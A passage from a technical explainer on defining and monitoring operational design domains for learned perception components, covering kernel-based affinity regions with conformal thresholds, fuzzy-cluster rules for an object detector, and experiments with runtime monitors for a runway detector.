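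αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ²)

Here σᵢₖ is the width of hill i along parameter k. The affinity of a condition x combines all the hills:

α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two anchors each contribute 0.6, the affinity is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Ten anchors contributing only 0.2 each give 0.89, so many distant anchors can add up to a high affinity. The hills therefore have to narrow as records accumulate. The method limits their width to √(ln N) times the median distance between an anchor and its nearest neighbour, where N is the number of anchors, and narrows the hills around isolated anchors further. In a test on a square with sides of 10 units, hills of fixed width made the region extend past the true boundary by up to 3.4 units as anchors were added. With the adjusted widths, the overhang shrank to 0.1 units.

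A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold, which comes from in-domain records set aside at the start. To wrongly exclude at most 10% of future in-domain records, the tester sorts the affinities of, say, 99 set-aside records and takes the tenth-lowest as the threshold. This is conformal prediction again, so the 10% limit requires future records to be exchangeable with the ones set aside. In tests with a 10% target, the method wrongly excluded between 9.9% and 10.4% of in-domain records.

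The threshold's guarantee covers wrongly excluding a good condition, which restricts use of the vehicle. It does not cover wrongly including a bad one, which matters more for safety because it can cause an accident. The method offers a partial defence against this error. If the tester supplies conditions known to lie outside the ODD, an algorithm finds the one with the highest affinity, shrinks the hill that contributes most to it, and repeats until the affinity of every supplied condition is below a chosen limit. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process ends, but it guards only against wrongly including the conditions the tester supplied.

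Their main case is a pair of simplified systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. The known ODDs are simple ranges, so they could check the result:

| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Threshold for 10% wrongly excluded records | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Accepted samples that were truly inside | over 99% | over 99% |
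| Samples inside the known ODD that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

The last row need not conflict with the 10% target. The target concerns new records that resemble the old ones, and the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the known ODD.

Another test cut out the region of the vertical system's domain where aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in height and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull of the remaining records wrongly accepted 55% of new points from this region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it was also given the removed records as examples of points outside the domain.

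None of this shows that a component works inside the region. Christensen and colleagues state that the ODD includes unsafe conditions that occur in the records and omits good conditions that don't. Suppose the invented vehicle drives home at 15 m/s in 10 lux every evening. Its records for those conditions are dense and the affinity is close to 1, but the camera meets its contract in only 79% of runs.

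Testers also can't fix this by labelling each record with the outcome of its run. At that evening condition, 79% of the records would count as "inside", even though the condition falls short of 0.95. At a condition that just reaches 0.95, one run in twenty fails, and its record would count as "outside" even though the condition is acceptable.

Whether a tester needs both the map and the affinity depends on the parameters. If the map covers speed and light, and the tests spread evenly over both, an affinity over the same two axes adds little, because the surrogate's uncertainty already shows where data are missing. Both are needed when use can differ from the tests in ways that the map has no axis for, such as temperature, road type or snow. The anchors should then be the conditions of the test runs, with these extra parameters included, and the vehicle may use the camera only if

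α(x) ≥ threshold and lower bound of f(x) ≥ 0.95

The affinity check would stop the camera in a bright snowstorm unlike anything in the tests, and the map would stop it on a familiar road that is too dark.

### Rules that people can read

An affinity over 600,000 anchors is a poor basis for a discussion with a regulator. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* aims for rules in words. The study ran a YOLOv5 object detector on street images and recorded each image's weather, scene, time of day, and quality measures such as brightness and contrast. A learning algorithm then grouped similar conditions into ten fuzzy clusters, in which an image's degree of membership falls with its distance from the cluster's typical example. Each cluster has a rule of the form "if the conditions are near this example, the detector is reliable" (or unreliable).

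Eight clusters were classified as reliable and two as unreliable. The paper expresses them as statements of the kind ISO 34503 provides for. The operational design domain (ODD) includes clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather, on city streets and highways, at any time of day. It conditionally excludes poor visibility in the city on clear nights and overcast days. About 87% of the validation images fell inside this ODD.

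These statements are easy to read, but two problems limit what they can support. The exclusions list the image values of a single typical example, such as a brightness of 18.167, rather than a range. A reader can't tell whether a brightness of 25 is excluded, which is the kind of dispute that ISO's objective boundary should prevent. The label "reliable" is also loose. The paper's results imply that the detector missed at least one object in about 40% of the images inside the ODD, although few of these misses were dangerous.

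The form of the statements is still useful. A tester could fill it with numbers from a satisfaction map, as in the table of light readings and speeds above, and keep the typical images as illustrations.

The paper also used its rules as a monitor that warns of errors while the vehicle is driving. The monitor rarely interrupted a working detector, but it caught only about 4% of the images with missed objects and none of the dangerous misses. The validation images contained only about eleven dangerous misses, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would do on more data.

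### Monitoring the limits

ISO 34503 does not cover the monitoring of ODD parameters, so developers have to work out how a vehicle detects that it is leaving its limits. It has to detect this early enough to slow down. Suppose the invented vehicle drives at 20 m/s in daylight towards a tunnel lit at 200 lux, where the table allows 10 m/s. Braking gently at 3 m/s², it needs 50 metres to slow down. A light sensor on the roof reacts only at the entrance, so the vehicle has to know about the tunnel in advance. Readings that hover around a limit would also make the system keep switching on and off. A stricter limit for switching back on, such as 800 lux after a stop at 650, prevents most of this.

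Some conditions have no dedicated sensor. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether general models that process images and text can recognise them, using 232 concepts from road markings to types of hail. The best prompts gave the model precise definitions, split the task among several "experts" and asked for step-by-step reasoning. But with this image set, the team measured only how often a model recognised a condition that was present, not how often it gave a false alarm. A model that monitors the ODD is also a learned component, and it may work worst in some of the conditions it is supposed to detect, such as fog.

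Dario and colleagues measured the effect of monitoring on a runway detector. They defined its ODD by a "landing cone", which sets a range for each of six parameters. For example, the aircraft has to be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with its wings tilted by at most 10 degrees. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in an existing training set fell inside the cone, and they trained the detector on those alone.

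They then tested three monitors on 2,212 new images. The ODD monitor rejects images from outside the cone. A second monitor rejects images whose brightness, colour saturation or level of detail is unusual compared with the training images. The third looks for unusual activity inside the network. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images:

| Monitors in use | Errors caught (share of all images) | Errors left | Good results rejected |
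|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| ODD and unusual images | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

According to the second row, the ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of all images. The detector was wrong on 22% of those and on just under 20% of the images inside the cone, so the edge of this ODD hardly separates good performance from bad. It marks where the aircraft should be during a landing, which is reasonable to monitor but does not replace a limit based on measured performance. A satisfaction map over the same six parameters might have found a better boundary, or shown that these parameters have little to do with the errors.

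The ODD monitor also couldn't detect bad weather, since the data contained only the aircraft's position and attitude. When the team added artificial fog, blur or noise to the images, only the other two monitors could react. The monitor for unusual images often overreacted. With mild noise, it rejected almost every image, although the detector was still right on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other but reject too many good results for use in a safety-critical system.
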